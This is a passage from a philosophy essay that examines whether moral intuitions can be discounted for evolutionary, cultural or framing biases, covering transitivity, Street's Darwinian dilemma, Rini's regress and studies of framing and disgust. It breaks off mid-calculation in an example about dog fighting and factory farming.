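The argument about Mary assumes that we should keep the formal principles and give up whatever conflicts with them. Some philosophers have rejected a formal principle instead. Rachels (1998) grants that transitivity has great intuitive appeal but argues that it is false. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, presents one of Rachels's examples as a series of 26 experiences. The first is a year of excruciating agony, and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before it but is only slightly less painful. The last is over 33 million years of mild discomfort, like that of a hangnail. To many people, each experience seems worse than the one before it, yet the last seems better than the first. If all these judgments are correct, "better than" isn't transitive.

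In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) distinguishes the view that how good something is depends only on its own features from the view that it can also depend on what we compare it with. On the second view, duration could matter a great deal when we compare neighboring experiences in the series, and much less when we compare the agony with the hangnail.

Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, traces the judgments about pain to an influence that does not track the truth. Psychologists have found that when two options are similar in one respect, people give that respect too little weight and concentrate on the other. Neighboring experiences are similar in intensity, so we concentrate on their duration. When we compare the first experience with the final one, the huge difference in intensity takes most of our attention, and other studies suggest that people often neglect the duration of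 pain. We would therefore be likely to make these inconsistent judgments whether or not "better than" was transitive.

This is an undercutting defeater of the kind Huemer recommends looking for, although it involves none of the four influences he lists. It doesn't show which judgment in the series is mistaken. Voorhoeve also doubts that the judgments are widespread. Temkin has a similar series that begins with curing one person's fatal illness and ends with curing headaches in a vast number of people. In the only relevant study Voorhoeve knew of, a minority of people accepted both of the principles that together produce the conflict.

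Nebel defends transitivity without assuming it, by adding three years of ecstasy to every experience in the series and supposing that this is just enough to make the first one neutral overall. The fourth now combines the ecstasy with eight years of terrible pain, so it is surely bad. Each later experience is worse than the one before, and anything worse than something bad is itself bad, so the last experience is bad too. But the first is supposed to be worse than the last, so something neutral would be worse than something bad, which seems impossible. Another formal intuition therefore gives transitivity some support, though someone who distrusts formal intuitions in general could question both.

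Other explanations of why the series is tempting keep transitivity. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some steps in such sequences are only "almost better", a relation that, unlike "better", can form a cycle. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, proposes that some of the options may have values that we can't measure against each other. He prefers this to denying transitivity, which would probably lead to skepticism about practical reasoning. If every option is worse than some other, a person who wants to avoid choosing a worse option can't choose any of them.

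### Where does the sense of obviousness come from?

Even if transitivity is true, our confidence in it may rest on less insight than Huemer believes. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, shows that transitivity doesn't follow just from the idea that each thing has a fixed value of its own. Suppose that Alan prefers apples to bananas to cherries, Betty prefers bananas to cherries to apples, and Chico prefers cherries to apples to bananas. If one snack is better than another whenever it is better for most people, then apples are better than bananas, bananas than cherries, and cherries than apples, even though nobody's preferences change between comparisons. To rule out such circles, we also need an assumption about how different kinds of value combine, for example that we can add them up into a single number.

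Muñoz doesn't think majority rule is a plausible theory of value, because it ignores how much better one option is than another. But his argument raises the possibility that we find transitivity obvious because we think of simple examples, such as hot coffee being better than lukewarm coffee and lukewarm coffee being better than none. If so, even this formal intuition could come partly from overgeneralizing.

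Professional training may also bias abstract intuitions, even if Huemer is right that culture at large can't easily do so because society has no clear rules about them. Philosophy departments do have strong opinions about abstract principles. The belief Cohen acquired at Oxford, that some truths depend on meaning alone, was as abstract as any of Huemer's examples, yet where someone had studied still seemed to predict whether they held it. Economists and decision theorists likewise learn to treat transitivity as a requirement of rational choice. Nearly all of them accept it, but because they were taught to, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

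Particularists such as Dancy have a deeper objection to starting with principles. They hold that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one situation may count against it in another. For instance, giving someone pleasure usually counts in an act's favor, but a torturer's enjoyment may make torture worse. If particularists are right, we have to understand cases before we can know which generalizations hold. Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, summarizes a related idea of Temkin's, that the factors relevant to comparing two alternatives may vary with the alternatives.

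A defender of principles can answer that formal intuitions leave open which features matter, so they are compatible with much of what particularists believe. The particularist has a stronger case against abstract intuitions that have moral content. We found the exception to the principle about causation by trusting a verdict about a case. If we heavily discount all concrete moral verdicts, we lose the main way of finding exceptions to moral principles, and overgeneralizations will go uncorrected.

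### Does the method favor consequentialism?

Huemer thinks that consequentialism may well fit formal constraints better than rival theories, and that if it does, we should perhaps accept it despite its unwelcome verdicts about cases. *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* points out that he is a deontologist, so he evidently isn't convinced by his own argument.

The formal intuitions can't support consequentialism by themselves. Huemer recognizes that they are not enough to generate any substantive ethical theory. Ethical egoism can satisfy them, and so can a perverse theory on which the best outcome is the one with the most suffering, since it could rank outcomes transitively and add up the effects of Mary's dials. To reject that theory we need the intuition that suffering is bad, which has moral content and which evolution might well have given us.

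Consequentialists could add the abstract intuition that the right act always has the best consequences. This is the kind of intuition most prone to overgeneralization, and the case of the doctor who kills a patient for organs looks like a counterexample. Huemer describes it as an intuition of "many philosophers", and his own second rule is to avoid intuitions that few people share. Deontologists can also appeal to an abstract intuition, that we must not treat people as mere means.

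The case of Mary gives deontologists a reason to revise their principle. But to show that they must abandon it instead, Huemer relies on verdicts about strange situations, such as Mary's turning the two dials ten years apart or forgetting who turned the first one. These verdicts are concrete intuitions about torture, and anyone who follows his method should treat them with caution. A deontologist could therefore give up a few of them and hold that harming someone is permissible when it is part of a plan that leaves that person, and everyone else, better off. This principle would allow Mary to turn both dials but would still forbid the doctor to take the organs, because the patient he kills gets nothing in return.

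## Can some intuitions be discounted without discounting them all?

Natural selection would obviously have favored the intuition that suffering is bad, which formal intuitions can't replace. If we discount intuitions that natural selection would have favored, it seems we should discount this one too. Critics of selective debunking think this problem is general, because an argument strong enough to remove an unwelcome intuition also removes the ones we wanted to keep, and there is no principled place to stop.

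### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) starts from judgments that people in most societies accept, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have a reason to be good to people who have been good to us. We could have thought instead that strangers come before our children, or that a kindness deserves an injury in return. Creatures with those values would have left few descendants, and such views are rarely among anyone's deepest convictions.

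In her view, selection acted on basic tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel toward feeding its chicks, and not directly on moral beliefs. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own. If we had evolved to feel as they do, our considered views about killing children would probably be different.

Street concludes that natural selection has influenced our whole system of values, and she asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truth. If they say there is no relation, then our values could match that truth only by luck, just as a boat steered by the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Most of our value judgments would then probably be mistaken.

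A realist could say instead that ancestors who grasped moral truths had more descendants, much as faster cheetahs did. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. In her view, judging that we should return favors was useful because it got our ancestors to return them, just as a reflex gets a hand off a hot surface. The judgment would have had this effect whether or not it was true. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require independent moral truths, and she also finds it clearer and more informative.

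Street avoids skepticism by rejecting realism and holding that what is valuable depends on our attitudes. Huemer can't do the same, because he thinks only a realist can call an influence on our attitudes a bias.

Street thinks reflection can only test our values against each other, so it can't correct for evolution's influence on them as realists might hope. She compares it to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

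The comparison assumes that all the tools are contaminated. Kahane points out that when Street describes our values as saturated with evolutionary influence, she could mean all, most or just many of them. If she means many, and we can roughly estimate how strongly evolution influenced each one, we should lower our confidence in each accordingly. This is close to what Huemer recommends. Street also seems to have some way of telling which values evolution influenced more, since she supports her case with judgments that fit an evolutionary explanation especially well.

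### Where would the debunking stop?

Even so, Kahane doubts that anyone can use evolution to remove a few intuitions and leave the rest of morality largely intact. He takes one example from Greene, who imagines that we ignore distant children only because our ancestors never met anyone so far away. Greene would find it uncomfortable to defend a life of luxury on that basis, and thinks we should help distant children too. But evolution also explains why we care about nearby children, so an egoist could say that it is just as uncomfortable to sacrifice one's own welfare because of an evolutionary accident. Rachels and Alter's explanation of why we care about ourselves counts against the egoist in turn. Kahane wonders whether utilitarianism is "merely half-hearted scepticism".

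Explanations from culture can also apply too widely. Singer suggests that we may hold our views about abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated our society for two thousand years. Kahane replies that Nietzsche would have seen Singer's own utilitarianism as a leftover from Christian morality.

A utilitarian might accept that evolution gave us concern for our family and friends, and say that reason then extended this concern to everyone. Kahane compares this to a man who spends his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him there is nothing special about his own yard, so he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it doesn't help. If evolution discredits our concern for the people close to us, applying that concern more consistently won't make it more credible.

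The comparison works only if concern for strangers has no other support. The man's only reason to count distant grass is that he already counts his own. But a person might see that a stranger's agony matters without inferring it from their feelings about their family.

Kahane ends by saying that evolution may undermine none, some or all of our values. Selective debunkers need the answer to be "some", but he thinks this would turn out to mean very many, including our beliefs about pleasure, pain, health and death. Every current moral theory, including utilitarianism, came from reflection on intuitions that evolution had influenced. Kahane speculates that if anything survived thorough debunking, it might be an elevated form of perfectionism, closer to Nietzsche's views than to Singer's.

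### Universal benevolence and the badness of suffering

The best-known attempt to discount some intuitions and keep others starts from a problem that Sidgwick left unsolved. He found two principles self-evident: that it is rational to pursue one's own good, and that the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other, which is called universal benevolence. The two can conflict, and Sidgwick thought reason couldn't then tell us what to do (Hauskeller, 2015). De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolution can settle the matter. Selection would have favored people who put themselves and their families first, so it explains the appeal of egoism and partiality. It would not have favored equal concern for everyone, so they think we accept universal benevolence because we can reason.

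Other philosophers dispute this asymmetry. *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* (Crisp, 2016) holds that egoism is no more open to debunking than universal benevolence, and *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* (Andes, 2019) argues that benevolence is open to it too. Crisp's *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), which discusses an article of the same title, contrasts the stability of utilitarian reasons with the vulnerability of egoism once we examine its assumptions about evolution and personal identity.

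Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, adds that egoism may be the wrong target. Egoists think that each of us has reason to promote *only* our own good. Acting on that principle would probably have gone badly for our ancestors, who lived in small communities, so evolution may explain why most of us reject it. Evolution more plausibly explains the belief that our own good gives us *some* reason to act, but universal benevolence also implies that belief.

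In his main objection, he grants the asymmetry. The principle of universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. It gives no guidance unless we know that suffering is bad for people, or that something else is good or bad for them. And the belief that pain is bad has as clear an evolutionary explanation as any moral belief could have. Street notes that a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants.

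De Lazari-Radek and Singer's own argument also seems to depend on this explanation. A tendency to favor oneself is useless to an animal that has no idea what is good for it. If selection favored self-concern, it must also have favored some aversion to pain, injury and death. So it would be hard for them to say that evolution explains partiality but not the belief that pain is bad.

Kahane concludes that if the argument against partiality succeeds, a parallel argument undermines the belief that suffering is bad. Less familiar accounts of a good life might survive, such as those centred on celibate communion with God or the contemplation of deep philosophical truths. Someone could combine one of these accounts with universal benevolence and get a strange kind of utilitarianism, in which suffering doesn't matter in itself.

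### How de Lazari-Radek and Singer answer

De Lazari-Radek and Singer saw part of this problem. They answer that if evolution explains every theory of well-being, no theory has the advantage of being the only one it can't explain. This doesn't show that all the theories are false, and we are left with whatever other reasons we had for preferring one to another.

Kahane replies with the case of a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great, then discover that brainwashing produced all their opinions of him. They shouldn't simply resume their argument, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great. The reply seems right. Discounting two theories of well-being equally may not favor either one, but it leaves us with less reason to think either is true.

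De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cite *Darwin and moral realism* (2011), in which Skarsaune considers separately what follows if a value judgment is true and if it is false. If pain is bad, evolution led us to a true belief about it, even though selection doesn't track moral truth. If pain isn't bad, our values are seriously mistaken, but they would be mistaken whatever evolution had done. This gives us no reason to think that pain is bad unless we may assume it at the start. Kahane objects more generally that anything that rescues the belief that suffering is bad seems to rescue partiality as well.

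| A way to keep the belief that suffering is bad | How it also helps partiality |
|---|---|
| Reason independently confirms what evolution inclined us to believe | Many people find special duties to their children plausible on reflection |
| We may assume that suffering is bad when we ask whether evolution misled us | We may equally assume that parents owe more to their own children |
| Moral truth depends on our attitudes, so evolution can't lead us away from it | Most people's attitudes are strongly partial |

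Another defense, which *Out Of Their Depth?* criticizes, separates judging that pain is bad from being motivated to avoid it. Evolution clearly explains the motivation. But an animal that already avoids pain may gain nothing from also judging that pain is bad, so perhaps selection didn't produce the judgment. *Out Of Their Depth?* answers that a belief can be open to debunking even if selection didn't favor it directly. The defense would also protect partiality, since a mother who already loves her child may gain nothing from also judging that she owes the child more than she owes a stranger.

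One could instead say that we know by introspection that pain is bad. But Kahane distinguishes knowing what pain is like from knowing that it is bad. Evolution could explain why we judge pain to be bad even if we know exactly how it feels, and it is unclear how introspection could reveal an objective fact about what everyone has reason to avoid.

### What changes if we only reduce an intuition's weight?

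Kahane's dilemma assumes that a successful debunking argument removes a belief's justification. If we only give an intuition less weight, the result depends on how strong the opposing intuitions are. The intuition that I may save my own child before several strangers conflicts with universal benevolence. If evolution explains that intuition much better than it explains universal benevolence, discounting the intuition could be enough to change our minds. But hardly anyone has the intuition that agony is good, or that it doesn't matter, so there may be little to outweigh the intuition that suffering is bad, even after a heavy discount.

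Huemer can therefore treat suffering and partiality differently while accepting that both intuitions have an evolutionary explanation. Self-interest and loyalty to our own group also make it easier to accept that we may put our own people first, but they would more naturally lead us to ignore an enemy's agony than to accept that it is bad.

A drawback of this solution is that we would have to be much less confident that suffering is bad than most of us are. It also works only if some evidence remains that suffering is bad. If evolution would certainly have made suffering seem bad whether or not it was, its seeming bad is no evidence that it is, and the lack of a rival view wouldn't help.

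We might still have a practical reason to go on relieving pain. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, which summarizes a recent dissertation, argues that giving up our moral beliefs could lead us to do serious wrong if moral realism is true. If realism is false, keeping them does little harm beyond leaving us with some false beliefs. The same reasoning suggests that we should go on treating suffering as bad even if we aren't sure that it is, but it gives no further evidence that suffering is bad.

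### Six witnesses to a robbery

Huemer thinks Street underestimates what we can learn by comparing unreliable intuitions with each other. He imagines a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same license plate for the getaway car, while the other four report four different plates. At least four of the six are wrong, but the detective can be confident that the two who agree are right.

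If a plate has six characters, each of which can be any of 26 letters or 10 digits, there are 36⁶ possible plates, or about 2.2 billion. Six witnesses make 15 pairs. If they all picked plates at random, the probability that any two would match is therefore about

15 / 36⁶,

or 1 in 145 million. A coincidence is so unlikely that the matching witnesses probably both saw the plate.

Suppose, likewise, that only a third of our moral intuitions are accurate, and that different influences have pushed the rest in different directions. The accurate ones would tend to fit together, while the mistaken ones would fit neither with them nor with each other. If one coherent group was much larger than any other, we would have some reason to think it was roughly correct. Street's image of contaminated tools is misleading here because a dirty cloth only makes things dirtier, while comparing two unreliable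 reports can reveal mistakes they don't share.

Huemer notes that the witnesses must be more reliable than chance, though they needn't be right most of the time. A witness who is right a third of the time does far better than chance when there are 2.2 billion possible plates. But many moral questions have only two answers, and someone who is right a third of the time about whether acts are permissible does worse than chance. Also, if six people answer a yes-or-no question, at least three of them must agree, whatever the truth is.

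Huemer can reply that he is interested in how intuitions about many questions fit together, and just 31 yes-or-no questions have about as many possible sets of answers as there are plates. But it is harder to tell when answers to different questions match. Two reports of a plate are either the same or not, whereas almost any set of moral intuitions will fit some principle if the principle is complicated enough.

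### Are our intuitions independent witnesses?

The detective keeps the witnesses apart because their agreement is much weaker evidence if their mistakes could have a common source. Suppose each has a one in three chance of reporting the plate correctly, and their mistakes are random. If two of them agree, the odds are more than 500 million to 1 that they are right. If there is also a 1% chance that a bystander told both of them the same wrong number before the detective arrived, the odds fall to about 11 to 1.

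Our intuitions may have had a bystander of this kind. The intuitions that put our children, our society and our species first fit together well because each favors those closest to us. If we looked only for the largest coherent group of intuitions, we might choose this one. But natural selection could have produced all three whether or not any of them was true, so their agreement is little evidence that they are true. Asking more people wouldn't help much either, because if everyone shares a bias, even unanimous agreement is weak evidence. The Humanist likewise warns that making biased judgments more coherent may only refine the bias.

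Two witnesses can be independent despite a common origin. All six witnesses inherited their eyes from the same distant ancestors, but this wouldn't make two of them misread a plate in the same way. We need to ask whether the common origin would have led both to make the same mistake.

Coherence is therefore most useful once we have considered which way each bias pushes. If members of two rival gangs report the same license plate, we can rule out that they are protecting the same friend. In ethics, concern for an enemy's suffering goes against loyalty to our own group, and the intuition that a judge must not be lenient to his own son goes against loyalty to family. Both intuitions fit the idea that people matter equally. Loyalty doesn't explain this agreement, though another influence might, such as an upbringing that stressed fairness.

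None of this would persuade someone who thinks our moral intuitions are no better than chance to begin with. Huemer says coherence can only increase justification that intuitions already have. His reply therefore shows that Street can't infer general skepticism from the fact that most intuitions are unreliable, but it doesn't show that any of them are reliable. That depends on whether evolution gives us reason to think our moral sense is unreliable in general, which Vavova and Koon disagree about.

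Huemer finds it implausible that nobody knows whether the serial killer Ted Bundy's murders were wrong. Kahane considers a similar response, that we are more certain it is wrong to set fire to cats for fun than of any premise in a skeptical argument. But he points out that our feeling of certainty might also have a debunking explanation. And if the skeptical argument fails, we still need to know which premise is false. If evolution does track moral truth, for example, nobody can use it to discount any intuition.

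### Can reflection free itself from evolution?

Some realists think we can find moral beliefs that evolution never influenced. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, observes that the main evidence of evolution's influence on our moral beliefs is that many of them would have helped our ancestors. By that standard, beliefs that wouldn't have helped probably came from somewhere else. His examples are compassion for vulnerable strangers, kindness to small animals, concern for future generations and speaking truth to power. We could use beliefs like these to test the ones that evolution would have favored. He thinks this is more promising than using Huemer's formal intuitions, which he considers too few and too thin in content to support particular moral beliefs.

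Debunkers can reply that evolution influenced these beliefs indirectly. For instance, sympathy may have evolved because it made people care for their relatives, and then spread to strangers and small animals. Shafer-Landau accepts that this is possible, but says debunkers would need such an explanation for every credible belief of this kind. If they insist that one must exist even when they can't find it, their theory becomes difficult to test.

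The Humanist suggests that debunkers can avoid this work by aiming at the capacity for moral thought itself. If that capacity evolved because it helped people cooperate, as Joyce proposes, then every moral belief is in doubt, including those that didn't help anyone reproduce. But Shafer-Landau points out that we also do chemistry with evolved brains. This doesn't discredit chemistry, because evolution hasn't pushed us toward some beliefs about chemistry and away from others. An evolved capacity is suspect only if we have some further reason to expect mistakes from it. The Humanist replies that we have independent reasons to trust our senses, such as successful predictions, and no obvious counterpart for morality.

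The philosopher William FitzPatrick thinks trained moral reflection can be independent of evolutionary influence, as reflection in mathematics and science is. If someone asks why we condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls, we say it is cruel and unjust and deprives them of central human goods. On his view, we condemn it because we understand that these features make it wrong, not merely because evolution disposed us to.

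McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, replies that we can't work out by reflection whether an act is wrong unless we already have some idea of what makes acts wrong, and that idea ultimately comes from intuition. McKay compares the realist to a scientist who learns that incompetent assistants have collected inaccurate data. Thinking carefully about the data won't make it accurate. The scientist could correct it with knowledge from elsewhere, but McKay thinks all our moral knowledge would depend on the same suspect intuitions. McKay exempts mathematics and science because accuracy in them helped our ancestors survive, which is also why Huemer exempts eyesight.

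McKay also doubts that culture could supply better starting points. The belief that contraception is wrong, for example, may spread because people who hold it have more children. Even the belief that everyone should have access to education may have spread partly because it makes societies richer. Beliefs shaped by either kind of selection therefore probably don't track moral truth. But McKay thinks beliefs that selection hasn't shaped are no more likely to track it, since our basic capacities for finding the truth are reliable only because selection weeded out the inaccurate ones.

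This is a serious challenge to Huemer, who prefers intuitions that have no evolutionary explanation, because McKay would say that lacking one is itself a reason for doubt. Huemer could answer that an intuition gives us some justification unless we have a reason to distrust it, and that not knowing its origin isn't such a reason. McKay accepts that we don't generally need to explain why our faculties are reliable. So the dispute is about whether intuitions that selection didn't shape are likely to be wrong or just of unknown reliability.

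Shafer-Landau and Terence Cuneo try to avoid intuition altogether. They argue that some moral claims, such as "cruelty is wrong", are true because of the concepts involved. McKay answers that understanding the concept of a mermaid is enough to know that mermaids have tails, but not that they exist. Likewise, if wrongness is part of the concept of cruelty, we still need to know whether any real act is cruel in that sense. But McKay allows that formal principles such as the transitivity of "better than" may be conceptual truths.

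Moral reflection also uses abilities that aren't specific to morality, such as noticing inconsistencies and working out what other people feel. Accuracy would have been useful in both, so McKay's argument gives us no reason to distrust them. They can show me that your pain is much like mine, and that I have no good reason to treat mine as special. This supports universal benevolence, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer hope, but it doesn't show that pain matters. To believe that, I still rely on an intuition that evolution would have favored. To decide how far to discount it, I need to know whether evolution distorts judgments about pain, and the philosopher Regina Rini argues that questions of this kind lead to a regress.

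## How do we know which influences distort moral judgment?

An experiment might show that jurors find a defendant more blameworthy if he is black. Another might show that they find someone who poisoned a coworker more blameworthy if he did it on purpose. In both, changing one detail changes the verdict. We call race a distorting influence and intention a proper one because we believe that intention affects how much someone is to blame and that race doesn't, and we can't learn that from the experiments.

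Kumar and May (2019) conclude in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that a debunking argument needs a moral premise as well as a psychological one. The argument succeeds only if we find the moral premise more plausible than the belief in question.

This qualifies Huemer's claim that evidence of bias need not be moral. When we discounted the landlord's verdict, we made the moral assumption that her income isn't what makes rent control unjust. This assumption is easy to miss because nobody would deny it. It is harder to find an undisputed assumption which shows that evolution distorts our judgments about pain.

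A few debunking arguments need no moral premise. The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill distrusts moral judgments that come from sympathy because sympathy misleads people about the facts. People think members of other groups feel less pain than members of their own, and some people sympathize with robots. If someone condemns an act because they think it causes pain, showing that they are bad at telling what causes pain is enough to cast doubt on their judgment. But this kind of argument can't settle a dispute between people who agree on the facts.

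### Rini's regress

Rini asks what supports the debunker's moral premise. Calling a process unreliable about morality requires some view of what is right or wrong. "We cannot say this without making some moral judgments ourselves," she writes in a passage quoted in *Debunking Arguments*, a set of online lecture notes. We can then ask where those judgments came from.

One of her targets is an experiment by the philosopher Matthew Liao and colleagues. In their Loop case, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five people if the one person's body didn't stop it. Among participants who had just read the footbridge case, 56% disagreed that it was permissible to redirect the trolley. Among those who had just read the ordinary side-track case, 34% disagreed. Yeo (2020), in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, sets out Rini's challenge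 to this debunking argument roughly as follows:

1. Verdicts on the Loop case change with the order of reading, but the moral truth about a case doesn't, so these verdicts fail to track the truth.
2. We believe that moral truth doesn't depend on order because we won't say of any particular act that it is wrong when read about first and permissible when read about second.
3. Those are moral judgments too. If they resemble the ones we have just found unreliable, we should check them.
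4. To check them we need more moral judgments, which we would have to check in the same way, and so on.

Rini concludes that the debunker never justifies the debunking claim. Sidgwick had used a similar regress argument against critics who demand proof that an intuition's causes are reliable.

Yeo's first reply, to the second step, is that we may not need to consider particular acts, because it seems obvious in itself that moral truth doesn't depend on the order in which people read about cases. Rini answers that order might matter to truth in other areas. For instance, two claims about what would have happened can both seem true in one order but not in the other. Yeo doubts that their truth changes, and finds it hard to imagine that the best move in a chess game could depend on when someone hears about it.

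Rini also compares the debunker to a person testing whether a cat can recognize spiders, who presumably has to know which objects are spiders. Yeo shows that this isn't always necessary. Suppose one box holds a spider and another holds a ball of dust, and neither ever moves. If the cat pounces on each box half the time, we can know that it is bad at recognizing spiders without knowing which box holds the spider. Likewise, someone whose verdict on the Loop case would change with the order in which cases are presented must be wrong in one of the two orders, whichever verdict is correct.

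The third step is also open to question. One unreliable moral judgment gives us reason to doubt others only if they are likely to have the same fault, which we can test. In one experiment, verdicts on the footbridge case didn't change significantly with the order of the cases, so a debunker could rely on those verdicts. The premises debunkers use most are about which features of a case matter morally. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing didn't affect people's intuitions about this. But many participants disagreed with claims about relevance that intuitionists consider self-evident.

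Even if the doubt does spread, Yeo argues that it only weakens the debunking argument. Suppose new evidence raises our justification for the moral premise by 0.1. Let D be the fraction of this change that the intuition under attack loses, S the fraction of that loss that spreads to the judgments supporting the premise, and B the fraction of *that* loss that the premise suffers in turn. The premise then keeps

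0.1 − (0.1 × D × S × B).

If D is 0.5, S is 0.7 and B is 1, the premise keeps 0.065 of the 0.1 it gained. Yeo's calculation stops after one round, but a weaker premise casts less doubt on the intuition, so less doubt returns to the premise. If we keep adjusting until nothing changes, the premise keeps 0.1/(1 + DSB), or about 0.074. Even if all three fractions are 1, it keeps half of what it gained.

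Yeo's last reply is that we have an inconsistency to resolve whether or not anyone can win the argument with Rini. If we believe that order is irrelevant but trust verdicts that depend on it, we have to give up either the belief or the trust. Similarly, an optometrist can't prove that eyesight is ever reliable without using some eyesight, but that is no reason to stop testing people's eyes.

These replies are convincing for order effects, because hardly anyone doubts the premise. Yeo suggests that a debunking argument works if we have more justification for its moral premise than for the intuition it targets, and enough justification overall. By that standard, the belief that agony is bad would be very hard to debunk, since few moral premises are more secure. A critic would have to argue from premises about the nature of moral truth instead, as Street does against realists, and those are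 much more controversial.

### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May see a further problem for anyone who wants to debunk a large class of moral beliefs at once. The debunker has to find an influence that is both defective and a main basis for those beliefs. Kumar and May argue that the influences known to be defective have small effects, while those with large effects aren't clearly defective.

Evolution and emotion belong to the second group. Kumar and May compare them to a parent who punishes a child whenever the parent gets angry. The child will learn something true about morality if the parent gets angry when people lie, steal or treat others unfairly, but will learn to be quiet if the parent gets angry mainly about noise. Similarly, natural selection may have made us care about fairness and other people's suffering, which matter on most moral theories. We need to know what specifically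 triggers a reaction, not just that it comes from emotion or evolution.

Their main examples of defective but minor influences are framing and incidental disgust, which debunkers have often cited and psychologists have measured many times.

### How often does framing decide the verdict?

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same case differently because of its wording or its place in a series. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that such effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the reliability of these intuitions depends on how often framing changes people's judgments.

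In one experiment Demaree-Cotton reviews, a man named Nick lies about a defect in order to sell his car. When people read first about Nick lying to a stranger and later about him lying to a friend, 88% thought it was worse to lie to the friend. In the opposite order, 66% thought so. She infers that order determined the answer for 22% of people and made no difference to the other 78%. Across all the statistically significant effects she found, an average of about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same, ranging from 60% to 96%. Kumar and May rely on that average.

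McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how likely the frame was to have determined a given person's verdict. One reason is that changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 30% of people would switch one way and 8% the other, the groups would differ by only 22 points even though 38% would switch. The 80% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of people whose verdicts would stay the same. To measure switching directly, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthened the case against some moral judgments.

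McDonald and colleagues also combined the results of 109 articles with nearly 50,000 participants. They looked only at framing in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect was d = 0.50, but small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced it to 0.22. They think this makes moral intuitions less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. But if people would otherwise split evenly, a d of 0.50 is a gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups, and 0.22 is about 9, so the effect is no larger than she estimated.

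About 85% of these estimates also came from one story or a variation on it, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. In the original study, 72% of people favored a program that would save 200 of them for certain, but only 22% favored it when the description said that 400 would die. Demaree-Cotton left out studies that asked which program people would favor, because favoring an option isn't the same as judging it right. There is much less evidence on lying, cheating or breaking promises.

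In the probability model, a one in five chance that the frame determined a verdict would lower our confidence in that verdict from 80% to about 74%, if we don't know which way the frame pushed. This small discount would grow if several frames affected us at once. Three independent frames of this strength would determine about half of our verdicts, but Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how frames combine. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that a frame can change how strong an intuition feels without changing the verdict. That matters to anyone who weighs intuitions partly by strength, as Huemer does.

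### Disgust

Incidental disgust is disgust unrelated to the act a person is judging, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room. Kumar and May cite a meta-analysis of 50 studies in which such disgust made moral judgments slightly harsher (d = 0.11), but the effect disappeared after correction for publication bias. Several laboratories later repeated a well-known study of unpleasant tastes and failed to reproduce its result (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, 2020). *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* describes two further experiments, with 87 and 510 participants, whose results favored the hypothesis that disgust has no effect.

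None of this is about the disgust people feel at the act itself. Kelly, in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, argues that such disgust can't justify a moral judgment either. It evolved to protect us from poisons and parasites, where a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger, so it produces many false alarms. What disgusts people also varies a lot between cultures. Kumar and May answer that disgust can respond to morally relevant information and that people can learn to feel it at the right things, such as hypocrisy. But Kelly could reply that the hypocrisy itself justifies the judgment and the disgust adds no further justification.

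Huemer's doubts about sexual morality concern this second kind of disgust, so studies of bad smells neither support nor undermine them. His method also avoids part of the dilemma, because he only needs a reason to give an intuition less weight, and Kumar and May accept that a minor influence can slightly reduce a belief's justification.

Arguments against narrower sets of beliefs can avoid the dilemma. The 92-point gap between Ghana and Spain suggests that culture largely determines attitudes to homosexuality. If the question has a single answer, an influence that leads two countries to opposite verdicts must be misleading at least one of them. Kumar and May can accept this, since they object to arguments against large and varied classes of belief.

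### Comparing pairs of verdicts

Kumar and May recommend looking for the reason why someone judges two similar cases differently. Psychologists can rarely identify everything that makes a person condemn an act, but they can change one detail and see whether the verdict changes. Kumar and May's argument has this form:

1. A certain difference is the main reason why someone reaches different verdicts about two similar cases.
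2. That difference is morally irrelevant.
3. So the person is unjustified in holding at least one of the two verdicts.

In one example, Frank thinks dog fighting is wrong but sees nothing wrong with factory farming. His friend Dana points out that both inflict similar harms on animals. Suppose Frank discovers that he judges them differently only because dogs are familiar to him and farm animals aren't. Familiarity doesn't seem to matter morally here, so he should either condemn both practices or accept both, though the argument doesn't determine which.

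Frank's confidence in each verdict can decide the matter. Suppose he was 90% sure that dog fighting is wrong and 60% sure that factory farming is permissible, for unrelated reasons. Once he learns that the two must have the same status, the probability that both are wrong is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6),

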